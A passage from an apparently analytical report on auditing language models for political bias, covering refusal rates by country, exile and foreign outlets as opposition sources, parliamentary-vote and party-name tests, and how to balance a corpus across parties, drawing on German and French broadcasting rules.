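| Text justifying or satirising violence | 94% | 92% |

The 14% and 34% averages apply only to flyers and poems, and individual models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of these requests for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. The results for some other models are less clear because the published figures conflict. For example, the text reports no refusals at all for Gemini 3 Flash, but a table lists a 25% refusal rate on Taiwan.

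Taiwan is also the main exception to the pattern. It protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, which suggests that the models react to something besides local law, perhaps how sensitive a subject seems. Refusing doesn't imply support for the government. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, they often cited the danger to the user. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of permissive places. The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause of the differences.

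An auditor who gives a model government and opposition texts to summarise or rewrite should count refusals separately for each side. Leaving refusals out could hide the largest difference in treatment. If a model summarises every government article but refuses a third of the opposition ones, the summaries it does write may still look balanced.

### Should exile or foreign outlets fill the gap?

If a country has no legal opposition press, an auditor can leave that side of the corpus empty or fill it with sources from abroad. The best are usually exile outlets, run by journalists who have fled. After the authorities in Belarus shut down Tut.by, the country's largest news site, in 2021, some of its staff started a successor, Zerkalo, abroad. Exile journalists know the country and write for readers there. Leaving out their outlets would let a government decide the result of an audit by banning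 its critics.

The argument against including exile outlets is that nobody knows whom they represent. Auditors can estimate a legal opposition party's support from its votes and membership, but they have no such figures they can check for a banned movement. People who leave may be richer, more urban or more radical than those who stay. Exile outlets also depend on new funders, often foreign governments or foundations, and may write more about arrests and corruption than about schools or harvests.

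That last difference raises the same problem as the tabloids and broadsheets, since government articles may be dry announcements while exile articles may be angry investigations. Matching them by topic and length will help, but few exile articles will be similar to routine government announcements, such as one about a new bridge.

Diaspora outlets, which serve communities that settled abroad, are a weaker choice. They are sometimes the only source in a minority language, but the new country can shape their politics as much as the old one. Followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, founded *The Epoch Times* in the United States. The paper is fiercely critical of the Chinese Communist Party and has also strongly backed Donald Trump. An auditor who used it as the opposition side of a Chinese corpus would partly be measuring how a model treats the American right.

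Foreign broadcasters have professional editors, large archives and services in many languages. Their work is already in the training data. In WorldStateMedia, independent outlets supply 56% of the Amharic state media pages. Every Ethiopian outlet in the dataset counts as controlled, so the independent pages presumably come from foreign services such as Deutsche Welle's and the BBC's.

But a foreign broadcaster does not necessarily represent the domestic opposition. The BBC may report a dissident's demands without sharing them, and a government-funded station may follow its funder's foreign policy. Foreign services can also stop operating. Dragomir and Jasin report that funding freezes in 2025 left most of the US agency's broadcasters dormant and Voice of America with a third of its staff. A corpus that relied on Radio Free Asia for the Tibetan or Uyghur opposition would have a gap from 2025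 on.

Where a few critical outlets remain legal, they deserve a place in the corpus, but they may not be fully separate from the official press. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* (Schlessinger et al., 2025) examines how quotations spread between Russian outlets. One of them was Radio Echo Moscow, an independent station that the authorities took off the air in 2022. When the station used a quotation after state media had, the paper estimates that it did so because of state media in 24.7% of cases, close to the 24.2% average for other Russian outlets. The station may have disagreed with the government about what the quotations meant, but it was drawing on much the same material.

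The strongest argument for leaving the opposition side of the corpus empty is that it avoids inventing an opposition. The auditor can still use government texts alone to measure, for example, how often a model repeats an official claim without naming its source. But the auditor can't call the model balanced without opposition texts for comparison.

Using exile or foreign outlets as stand-ins for a missing opposition seems better than leaving that side of the corpus empty, provided the auditor labels them "exile" or "foreign" and not "the opposition". Newspapers from before a ban are a valuable addition. Hong Kong's *Apple Daily*, which closed in 2021, served the same city as the pro-Beijing papers of its day, so an auditor can compare articles from the same week on the same event. Its articles are out of date, but they don't share the exile outlets' distance from the country.

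Each kind of source should have its own label and result. Suppose a model's summaries keep 80% of the main claims in government articles, 60% in exile articles and 79% in local opposition articles from before the ban. Pooling the last two groups in equal numbers gives about 70%, which looks like a moderate bias against the opposition. The separate figures suggest the model has trouble with something particular to the exile articles, such as their style, their sources or events it knows little about. If the local opposition articles had also scored 60%, a bias against critics of the government would be much more likely.

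## Can votes, manifestos and speeches replace news articles?

Votes, manifestos and speeches are already linked to a party, so an auditor doesn't have to guess their slant. They are also easier to find than reliable labels for news outlets, since most democratic parliaments publish their records. They can replace news articles in tests of which parties a model sides with and whether it handles every party's language equally well, but they are a poor substitute in tests of how a model treats journalism.

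The party's name is a sufficient label only within one country. To compare Spain's Socialists with Norway's Labour Party, an auditor still has to place both on a common scale or assign each to a party family.

### Turning votes into a position

Chen and colleagues built their test, PoliBias, from the records of three parliaments.

| Country | Period | Motions | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
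| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

They took all the motions from a given period instead of choosing topics. From each motion they kept only the clauses that ask for action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. The model reads these clauses and must answer "for" or "against". In the Spanish test it may also abstain, as members of the Spanish parliament can.

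Chen and colleagues then place the model on two scales from the Chapel Hill survey (CHES), left-right and GAL-TAN. They use a method called partial least squares:

1. They write each party's votes as a row of numbers, with 1 for "for", −1 for "against" and, in Spain, 0 for an abstention.
2. They find the combinations of motions on which the parties' votes vary most closely with their CHES scores. A motion that splits left from right gets a large weight. One that every party supports gets none.
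3. They apply these weights to the model's votes.

In simplified form, the model's predicted score is *ȳ* + Σ *bᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ*), where *ȳ* is the parties' average CHES score, *xᵢ* is the model's vote on motion *i*, *x̄ᵢ* is the parties' average vote on it, and *bᵢ* is the motion's weight. To check the method, Chen and colleagues left out one party at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. The votes accounted for roughly 81–97% of the variation in CHES scores.

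### Left-wing votes, centrist positions

All three tests covered eight general models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. In the Netherlands, their responses agreed most with the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA and DENK, and least with the far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy. In Norway, they agreed most with the Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens, and least with the Conservatives and the Progress Party. In Spain, they again agreed most with the left, and least with the PP and especially Vox. A Norwegian model and a Spanish model, each tested on its own country, showed the same pattern.

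The positions on the map are more moderate. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on economics and about 5 to 6 on GAL-TAN, both on scales from 0 to 10. GroenLinks-PvdA and D66 score about 1 or 2 on GAL-TAN, so the models were closer to the Christian Democrats on that scale. Chen and colleagues describe the models as liberal-progressive in all three countries, which doesn't fit the Dutch GAL-TAN scores.

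Both results can be right if many of the votes are close to random. The formula adds up weighted votes, so every model that votes at random will land near the same point, probably in the middle of the map. If this point is 5 and a left-wing party is at 2, a model that votes with the party on half of the motions and at random on the others will agree with it 75% of the time but land at 3.5. An auditor can easily check for this by adding three dummy voters to the map, one that votes at random, one that always votes for and one that always votes against.

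### How far to trust the voting test

The map is based on very few parties. In Norway, the method finds weights for 10,584 motions from the scores of just nine parties, and countless sets of weights would fit those scores perfectly. Chen and colleagues got very similar placements from a second method, ridge regression, so the choice of formula seems to matter little. But tests that leave out a party only show that the weights work for parties. A language model may combine views that no party combines, and the data can't show where such a model belongs on the map.

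Some party records are also composites. The Dutch party NSC was new during the period, so Chen and colleagues gave it the earlier votes of its leader, Pieter Omtzigt. GroenLinks and PvdA merged, and they gave the merged party a 0 where the two had voted differently.

A bigger problem is a model's habit of answering "for", which makes its agreement with a party depend on how many motions that party supported. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, show how easily this can look like ideology. They gave four models 47 important proposals from 2024, along with speeches by the political groups. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B voted for all but four of the proposals, and Llama 3.1 8B for all but one. These votes matched the centre-left S&D and liberal Renew groups best, which the researchers connect to earlier findings of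 left-leaning bias, but voting "for" every time would have produced almost the same results.

The text around a proposal can also affect how a model votes. About two-thirds of the speeches supported the proposals. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with ones that argued the opposite, Llama 3.1 70B's votes in favour fell from 43 to 32, while neither Qwen model changed its votes. This supports the decision to cut the preambles from PoliBias.

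One remedy is to label each proposal as progressive or conservative, which is how Barmettler could tell that Grok 4.20's "no" votes on Swiss referenda reflected caution rather than ideology. The parties' votes show which side supports each motion, so researchers don't have to label thousands of them by hand.

Forcing a model to choose between "for" and "against" also hides its uncertainty. Chen and colleagues measured certainty by dividing the probability of the likelier answer by the sum of both probabilities. If a model gives "for" a probability of 0.36 and "against" 0.24, its certainty is 0.36/0.60, or 0.6. A score of 0.5 means both answers are equally likely. The GPT models nearly always scored close to 1, while Llama 2 7B often scored much lower, but an answer barely above 0.5 still counts as a full vote. Some models also refuse to vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 98% of the time in Barmettler's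 main referendum test.

Coalition discipline can make a party's votes differ from its programme. For most of the Dutch period, D66 governed with the VVD and two Christian parties, and governing parties often reject opposition motions whose aims they share. A model that agrees with D66's programme may therefore agree more with the votes of the left-wing opposition than with those of D66. The four parties ranked highest in the Dutch results were all in opposition throughout, as were the top three in Norway.

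That can't be the whole explanation, since Forum for Democracy was also in opposition throughout and scored near the bottom. In Spain, the PP was in opposition for most of the period and still scored low. But if many of the Spanish votes were on government proposals, a tendency to answer "for" would have raised the governing left's scores. The results probably do show a left-wing lean in these models, but its size is uncertain without a comparison with the dummy voters.

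Rewording the question barely changed the ranking of parties. Chen and colleagues tried wordings such as "agree" and "disagree", and also reversed the order of the two answers. Small models sometimes changed individual votes, but the GPT models rarely did. Mistral 7B was the only model that often failed to give a usable answer, which happened on 15% of the Dutch motions.

The age of the models is a harder problem. Chen and colleagues published their study in January 2026, but all eight general models date from 2024 or earlier, and the open-weight ones have at most nine billion parameters. The newer, larger models Barmettler tested were mostly centrist on real referenda. These two studies don't show whether the models changed or whether Swiss referenda and Dutch motions measure different things.

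### The same motion under another party's name

PoliBias also includes a test that avoids some of these problems. Chen and colleagues told the models that a motion came from a particular party, and repeated this for every party in that parliament. The motion's text stays the same, so any change in a model's vote must come from the party's name. Their Entity Bias Index is the change in the share of motions a model supports when a party is named. If a model supports 60% of motions with no party named and 48% when told they come from the PVV, its index for the PVV is −12.

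The clearest negative scores went to parties on the right: the VVD, SGP, PVV and Forum for Democracy in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the PP and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. Positive scores were smaller and followed ideology less closely.

This is better evidence of unequal treatment than the agreement scores, because coalition discipline can't affect it and a general tendency to answer "for" should largely cancel out. But some of the scores reflect a reaction to party names in general. Mistral 7B supported motions less when they carried the name of almost any Norwegian party, and DeepSeek 7B did the same with Spanish parties. An auditor should therefore compare each party's result with the result for the unnamed motion, and also with either the average for all parties or the result for an invented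 party.

The sponsoring party's name can also help clarify what a motion means. Without its preamble, a motion asking the government to "review" asylum rules could be a call for stricter rules if the PVV sponsored it, or more generous ones if GroenLinks-PvdA did. A model that changes its vote when the sponsor changes may be interpreting the text differently rather than showing bias against the party. The test would be more convincing on motions whose meaning is clear without a sponsor.

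### Are all parties' texts equally predictable?

Lerner and Yvon define fairness as a model predicting every party's texts equally well, and they measure this without asking the model to vote. Their method works even for base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions.

A model predicts text in pieces called tokens. A token with probability *P* costs −log₂ *P* bits, so an expected token costs little and a surprising one costs a lot. The cost of a whole text, its negative log-likelihood (NLL), is the sum:

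NLL = −Σ log₂ *P*(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens)

Longer texts cost more, so Lerner and Yvon divide by length in two ways. With *L* tokens and *C* characters:

- Perplexity = 2^(NLL/*L*)
- Bits per character = NLL/*C*

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Encoding them takes 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, or 8 in total. The perplexity is 2^(8/4) = 4, so the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the text has 16 characters, it takes 0.5 bits per character. Perplexity is generally not comparable between model families because they split text into tokens differently. Bits per character avoids that problem but still depends on a language's spelling.

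Lerner and Yvon used party programmes from 2018 onwards, which the Manifesto collection splits into sentences, and national parliamentary speeches from 2022 onwards, which come from ParlaMint. Together the two collections cover 36 languages.

Neither formula fully removes the advantage of longer texts, so Lerner and Yvon give each party the same mix of lengths. They sort the texts into 100 length bins and note the smallest number that any party has in each bin. These minimums set the mix, and each party then contributes as many texts as it can in those proportions. A simplified example with two bins shows how this works:

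| Party | Short texts | Long texts | Short texts kept | Long texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 120 | 80 | 120 | 60 |

The minimums are 40 short texts and 20 long ones, so every party ends up with two short texts for each long one. Party C has enough for three sets of 40 short and 20 long texts, so it keeps more texts.

This approach loses data. Lerner and Yvon left out parties with fewer than 100 texts, which are likely to be small parties, and their sets of Icelandic and Ukrainian manifesto texts shrank to 63 per party. The differences between parties were often not significant in those two languages, though they were in most of the others.

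### Portugal and the party families

Lerner and Yvon look most closely at Portugal, where nine parties have hundreds of texts in both collections. The table gives the average surprisal in bits for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The two columns aren't comparable because the speeches and manifesto sentences differ in length.

| Party | Speeches | Manifesto sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party (PCP) | 539 | 120 |
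| Left Bloc (BE), radical left | 574 | 125 |
| Livre, green left | 598 | 122 |
| Socialist Party (PS), centre-left | 521 | 117 |
| PAN, animal rights and environment | 570 | 113 |
| PSD, centre-right | 556 | 126 |
| Liberal Initiative (IL), free-market | 579 | 127 |
| CDS, conservative | 596 | 124 |
| Chega, far right | 592 | 141 |

Lerner and Yvon conclude that the Left Bloc and Chega are the hardest to predict and the Socialists the easiest, but their figures only partly support this. Chega's manifesto is the hardest to predict under all ten models, and about 20% harder than the Socialists' in this table. But speeches by Livre and the CDS are slightly harder to predict than Chega's in this table, and the Left Bloc is near the middle. PAN's manifesto is the easiest, or tied for easiest, under every model. The Communists' speeches are the easiest under four of the ten, so parties far from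 the centre are not generally harder to predict.

The ranking of party families is clearer. Lerner and Yvon ranked five families by how predictable their manifestos were in each of ten languages, including German, Spanish, Hebrew and Finnish. Scores ran from four points for the most predictable family to none for the least. If the order varied at random between languages, each family would average about 2.

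| Party family | Average points, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Nationalist manifestos are thus usually the least predictable, though points based on ranks don't measure the size of the gap. The ten models form five pairs, each a base model and the version trained to follow instructions, and the results within each pair are very similar. Lerner and Yvon therefore infer that the differences come from the original training on large text collections. That seems likely for predictability, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot's stated opinions, which later training can change much more easily.

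### Does it affect translation?

Unequal predictability would matter more if it made models worse at tasks people use them for. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had already tested translation with speeches from the European Parliament. Their corpus, 21-EuroParl, contains 72,234 sentences from 2009 to 2011, each available in 21 languages and labelled with the speaker's party, country and committee. This allowed them to compare all the parties within the same pair of languages.

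Five models translated the 23,386 sentences from 2011 in all 420 directions. The researchers scored the translations with sBLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the official translation, and COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality. Neither score is comparable across all language pairs, so the researchers ranked the eight political groups within each pair, from seven points for the best translated to none for the worst. Under a fair model, every group would average about 3.5 points. The later study compared these points with the models' perplexity on each group's sentences. The table shows both for Llama 3.1 70B, with perplexity measured on the base version.

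| Political group | Perplexity | sBLEU points | COMET points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL, radical left | 19.7 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| S&D, centre-left | 17.7 | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens/EFA | 21.0 | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| ALDE, liberal | 20.6 | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| EPP, centre-right | 17.8 | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| ECR, conservative | 21.6 | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| EFD, Eurosceptic right | 17.9 | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members without a group | 21.7 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

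The large mainstream groups get the best translations, and the radical left and the members without a group usually get the worst. The two measures give very different results for the Greens, who are slightly above average on sBLEU and next to last on COMET. Both measures are automatic, and Lerner and Yvon recommend checking the results with human judges before acting on them.

The points also make the gaps look larger than they are. This model's average sBLEU score for translations into English was 39.8 out of 100 for the radical left and 41.6 for the centre-left. The source language mattered far more, with average scores of 33.2 from Lithuanian and 48.7 from Spanish.

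Groups whose text is less predictable tend to get worse translations. When Lerner and Yvon measured the perplexity of a text on its own, all 20 correlations between perplexity and translation points were negative, from −0.26 to −0.88. But with only eight groups, a correlation weaker than about 0.74 could easily be chance, and 14 of the 20 were weaker than that. The radical left is also a clear exception, because its text is more predictable than the liberals' but gets the worst translations, while the liberals' text gets some of the best. Perplexity is therefore an easy first check in languages without parallel texts, but it can't replace a translation test.

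### Bias or a difference of style?

A party's text can be hard to predict because the model has learned too little about it, or because the text itself is less predictable. Information theory separates the two:

Average cost = unpredictability of the party's language + extra cost from the model's errors

Only the second part comes from the model. Suppose one party repeats stock phrases, so that even a perfect model would score 0.8 bits per character on its text, while another party's language is more varied and a perfect model would score 0.9. A model that adds 0.1 bits of error to each will score 0.9 and 1.0. Under Lerner and Yvon's definition this model is unfair, although it has learned both parties' language equally well. Nobody knows what a perfect model would score on real parties' text, so the measure can't separate the two parts.

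Lerner and Yvon stress that their results are consistent across models and languages. This rules out a quirk of one model but not an effect of style, since a text full of unusual names and figures would be harder for every model. Their translation study offers more useful evidence on topic. They used parliamentary committees as a stand-in for topic and tested whether the speaker's party still made a difference. It did in 405 to 419 of the 420 language pairs on COMET, depending on the model, but in only 255 to 331 on sBLEU. The language in which a politician originally spoke also affected the scores, and the parties are unevenly spread across languages. Controlling for original language instead of topic, Lerner and Yvon found that party still made a difference in 405 to 419 pairs on COMET, but in only 179 to 287 on sBLEU. Neither topic nor original language alone therefore explains all of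 the difference between parties, but two speakers from the same committee can still differ in vocabulary, sentence length and how much they improvise.

An auditor could get closer to an answer by using pairs of sentences that differ only in their politics, such as "We will raise the tax on inheritance" and "We will cut the tax on inheritance". The Korean and American benchmark Polar similarly pairs the same opening with opposed endings. Such sentences remove most of the style, but also much of what distinguishes a party's language.

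A parliament that uses a model to translate debates should care that one group gets worse translations, whatever the cause. Unequal predictability is therefore reasonable evidence that a model may work less well for some parties, but weak evidence that it is biased toward the other parties' policies.

### Party questionnaires and politicians' names

Parties' answers to questionnaires made for voters are a third kind of record. Every party responds to the same short statements, so coalition discipline and missing topics are less of a problem than with votes. But experts choose the statements, and there are usually only a few dozen per election.

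*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael et al., 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tested 39 models on party positions from the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official election questionnaire. The data cover 4,788 positions by 64 parties from the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. The models were asked whether a given party would agree with a statement, disagree or do neither, rather than for their own views. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini did best, with 67.1% of answers correct. Small European models had a median of 31.2%, no better than picking one of the three answers at random.

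This tests knowledge rather than political leaning, but unequal knowledge can also be unfair. A chatbot that is accurate about the Christian Democrats' positions but unreliable about a small party's will mislead that party's potential voters. Dalerci and colleagues break down their results by developer, region and model size, but an auditor interested in fairness would need them by party. The data average about 75 positions per party, which would allow a rough comparison.

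Researchers can test a model for bias by swapping politicians' names in sentences from real journalism. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, took 450 sentences from European news, split equally among positive, neutral and negative. They put 1,319 politicians' names into each and asked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, how the sentence portrayed the person. Across six languages, this produced nearly 25 million answers. They chose only sentences that stayed grammatical and plausible with any name, so changing the name should never change the answer.

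The models rated the same sentences more positively when they named left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians, and more negatively when they named right-wing and far-right ones. Larger models showed stronger differences. Replacing the real names with invented ones that matched each politician's gender, birth year and country removed most of the differences, so the models were reacting mainly to what they had learned about the politicians. Small differences remained, partly because the models rated women's names slightly higher.

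A model's knowledge about a politician, even if true, should not affect its answer here, because the question was only about the sentence. The study's weaker part is how it groups politicians. Elbouanani and colleagues put politicians from many countries into eight categories, most of them on one left-right line, and averaged the labels where a party had several. A finding about "the right" may therefore combine quite different parties. Most of the names are also familiar from Western media, so the study is less informative about politicians elsewhere.

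### What only journalism can test

Party texts mostly present one side in its own voice, while a news report combines several. A report might quote a minister who promises 50,000 new jobs, an opposition politician who calls the figure invented, and a statistician who says nobody can know yet. A model summarising the report could leave out the reply or state the promise as fact. A manifesto with the same promise contains no reply to leave out. The name test uses real news sentences, but one at a time, so it can't detect this either. Party texts also can't show which outlets a chatbot relies on when it searches the web.

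Votes, manifestos and speeches also represent only organised politics. Parties without seats have no voting record, and many voters hold combinations of views that no party offers. Where the government bans opposition, the official record contains only one side. Politicians' posts, like those in WorldPOLL, are less formal than speeches but have much the same limits.

An auditor can pair the transcript of a parliamentary debate with news reports about it. The transcript is a reliable record of which party made each argument. The auditor can then check which arguments a report includes, and which of those appear in the model's summary of the report. If a small party's argument is missing from the summary, the comparison shows whether the journalist or the model left it out.

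## What counts as balance when there are more than two sides?

Once an auditor has usable material from every party, they have to decide how much to take from each. An equal split is an easy choice for two sides of similar size, but with five parties of very different sizes, several splits are defensible. An auditor can reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which one they use.

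### Five ways to divide a corpus

Including **equal numbers of texts per party** assumes that every party deserves the same hearing, however many people support it. This underrepresents voters of large parties, and the result depends on how politicians have organised themselves. If the left has split into four parties and the right has one, the left gets 80% of the texts. If two of the left-wing parties merge, its share falls to 75%, although no voter has changed their mind.

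Dividing a corpus by each party's share of votes or seats treats voters equally, rather than parties. Small parties get few texts, and new ones may get none. Vote and seat shares can differ widely. In the 2024 British election, Labour won 34% of the votes and 63% of the seats, while Reform UK won 14% of the votes and under 1% of the seats. An auditor who divided 1,000 texts by seats would take about 632 from Labour and eight from Reform UK.

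A corpus can set **shares by audience**, weighting each side by how many people read or watch its outlets. This suits an audit of the news people actually read and watch. But it favours whoever can afford a large newspaper, and where the government controls television, it would give the government nearly the whole corpus.

One option is to include an equal number of texts for each position on an issue, regardless of party. If some people want to introduce a wealth tax, some want to study the idea and some reject it, each position gets a third of the texts. This makes room for views that no large party holds, but a view held by 3% of the public gets as much space as one held by 60%. The auditor also has to decide which positions are different enough to count separately.

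Square-root allocation gives each party texts in proportion to the square root of its seats, so a party with four times as many seats gets twice as many texts. Lionel Penrose proposed square roots in 1946 for countries' votes in an international assembly, but his argument concerned each citizen's chance of affecting the outcome, which has no counterpart in a collection of texts. For a corpus, the rule is only a compromise that gives large parties less than a proportional share and small parties less than an equal one.

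### One model, three averages

Suppose a parliament has five parties and the auditor wants 1,000 texts. The last column shows how often a hypothetical model treats each party's texts favourably.

| Party | Seats | Equal | Proportional | Square-root | Treated favourably |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 200 | 340 | 268 | 70% |
| B | 26% | 200 | 260 | 235 | 60% |
| C | 18% | 200 | 180 | 195 | 50% |
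| D | 14% | 200 | 140 | 172 | 40% |
| E | 8% | 200 | 80 | 130 | 30% |
| Model's average | | 50% | 56.4% | 53.4% | |

Political scientists measure how fragmented such a parliament is by its effective number of parties, 1/Σ*pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is each party's share of the seats. Here it is 1/0.2416, or about 4.1, so the parliament is about as fragmented as one with four equal parties. The figure is useful for comparing countries, but it isn't the number of parties to include. An auditor who rounded it down to four would drop Party E, which this model treats worst.

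None of the averages shows the 40-point gap between A and E. Under equal weights, a model with the opposite preferences, from 30% for A to 70% for E, would also average 50%, as would a model that treated all five parties identically. An auditor should therefore publish the result for each party and treat any average as a supplement.

Reporting those results separately requires enough texts for each party. The usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of texts. For Party E's 30%, the margin is 10 points with 80 texts and 6.4 with 200. With 80, the true rate could be from 20% to 40%, so the auditor could hardly tell E's treatment from D's. Party A's extra texts matter much less, since going from 200 to 340 only cuts its margin from 6.4 points to 4.9. These margins assume that the texts are independent, and an auditor learns less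 from ten articles about the same speech than from ten about different speeches.

The auditor can collect 200 texts per party and weight the results by seats afterwards. This gives the same 56.4%, with a margin of error of 3.2 points instead of the 3.0 from a proportional sample. Equal numbers therefore make the overall average only slightly less precise and the small parties' results much more precise. They seem the best default, as long as the smallest party has enough texts of suitable length.

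In a retrieval pool, the search step works with the actual mix of documents, and later weighting can't undo the effect of that mix. The auditor therefore has to choose a balancing rule in advance and, ideally, repeat the test with a second rule.

### How regulators divide airtime

Broadcasting regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. German broadcasters air short campaign films made by the parties and divide the airtime by "graduated equality". Medienanstalt RLP's *Informationen für rheinland-pfälzische Rundfunkveranstalter\*innen bezüglich der Ausstrahlung von Wahlwerbung* (2024), a regional regulator's guide to the rules, includes a sample schedule for a national election.

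| Party | Minutes each |
|---|---|
| CDU, SPD | 12 |
| Greens, FDP, AfD | 9 |
| CSU, Die Linke | 6 |
| BSW | 4.5 |
| Six parties outside parliament | 3 |

In German practice, a party with a full parliamentary group must get at least half as much time as any other party, and the largest party may get at most four times as much as the smallest. If the five invented parties all had full groups, proportional shares would break both limits, because A would get 4.25 times as much as E. Square-root shares would give A 2.06 times as much, slightly over the stricter limit of two. So German practice is much closer to the square-root compromise than to proportionality.

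The regulator also looks beyond the parliament that is up for election. Medienanstalt RLP's 2026 edition gives Die Linke three minutes in a state election, against four for the largest parties, because it had a group in the national parliament, though not in the state one. The FDP also gets three minutes, since it had a group in the state parliament but not the national one. An auditor working on Catalonia or Scotland must similarly choose between regional and national results.

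There is no fixed formula for a party's importance. *Präsenz politischer Parteien in Wahlbeiträgen des öffentlich-rechtlichen Rundfunks* (2018), a review by the German parliament's research service, finds that courts look mainly at the last election result and the party's prospects in the next one. For parties not yet in parliament, polls matter most. But one court was sceptical of a poll of only 500 people, and another held that forecasts from the final month before a vote can't show a lasting shift.

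Without a formula, decisions about balance can look contradictory. Etteldorf (2025), in *Administrative courts rule on access to public broadcasters' election debates*, describes two rulings from the same day in February 2025 on the new party BSW, which was polling at 4–6%. A court in Cologne let the national broadcaster ARD leave BSW out of a programme with the four strongest parties, whose leaders had a realistic chance of becoming chancellor. A court in Baden-Württemberg ordered a regional broadcaster to include BSW because the broadcaster had invited the FDP, which was polling similarly. The FDP had won 11.4% at the previous national election, but the judges gave more weight to current support.

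The two rulings can be reconciled. A programme or corpus can have a high entry threshold if its purpose justifies one, but the threshold must apply equally to every party. An auditor who includes one party because of seats it won in the past, but excludes another with the same support today, is making the regional broadcaster's mistake.

Shares based on seats can badly disadvantage a new party, as a former French rule shows. For parliamentary elections, parties in the National Assembly shared airtime on public channels, half for the majority and half for the opposition. Parties outside the Assembly got seven minutes before the first round and five before the second (Conseil constitutionnel, 2017). Emmanuel Macron's new party had no seats when it challenged the rule in May 2017, and it won a majority the following month. The court decided that airtime must not be clearly out of proportion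 to how representative a party is, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law.

For ordinary programmes, French broadcasters report politicians' speaking time every month to the regulator, Arcom. Arcom's then president described the system to a parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête concernant l'organisation des élections en France*, 2025). Arcom compares each party's time with its political weight, which it judges mainly by election results. During campaigns it also considers polls and how actively each candidate is campaigning. In the last fortnight before a presidential vote, the rule is strict equality between candidates.

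Arcom also requires comparable time slots, since an interview on the evening news is worth more than one at 3 a.m. In June 2026 it issued a formal notice to the public broadcaster Radio France. Nearly 60% of the far-right National Rally's speaking time on the station France Inter had aired at night, according to *Respect du pluralisme sur les antennes de l'audiovisuel public*, a written question from Ballard, one of the party's own MPs. Electron Libre's *RN sur France Inter* gives over 70% for France Info. A corpus can have the same flaw if it balances 200 front-page interviews from one party against 200 routine press releases from another.

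A fair division between parties can also hide one-sided coverage of the issues. Arcom's *Decision of 12 June 2026 issuing a formal notice* (2026) describes such a case at CNews, a French news channel. Arcom had found no significant breach of the rules on politicians' airtime in the first quarter of 2025. It then examined 168 hours of the channel's most-watched programmes from that March. On each of the five main topics, including security and the war in Ukraine, speakers broadly agreed or dissent was isolated in more than three-quarters of the segments. An auditor who counted only politicians' airtime would have missed this. The sample leaves out less popular programmes, but it is a good guide to what most viewers saw.

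Arcom judged the opinions in each segment without assigning the speakers to political camps, which the law does not allow it to do. Four associations had wanted 14 channels and stations to give every current of opinion time in proportion to its weight in French society. Conseil d'État's *Pluralisme à la télévision et à la radio* (2025) reports that France's highest administrative court rejected this because Arcom would have had to classify every participant. An auditor is free to classify participants, but would still have to decide how many French people belong to each current, and no election result shows those numbers.

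According to IRIS Merlin, the French rules allow a one-sided discussion in a single programme but forbid structural over-representation of one school of thought. This is a sensible standard for a corpus too, because an auditor who accepts only balanced articles will exclude most of what partisans write.

British broadcasters follow a looser rule called due impartiality, where "due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. The regulator, Ofcom, does not require equal time for every view. During elections, broadcasters weigh past results and current support, and decide for themselves how much coverage to give each party or candidate. This flexibility suits editors who make new decisions every day and answer for them afterwards, but it suits an audit less well because an auditor who can adjust the weights after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion.

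### Approval from every side

Stray and colleagues measure balance by people's reactions rather than the number of texts. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as much, and as equally, as possible. Approval is scored from 0 to 1. They collected answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph from each side.

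| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Most neutral answer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

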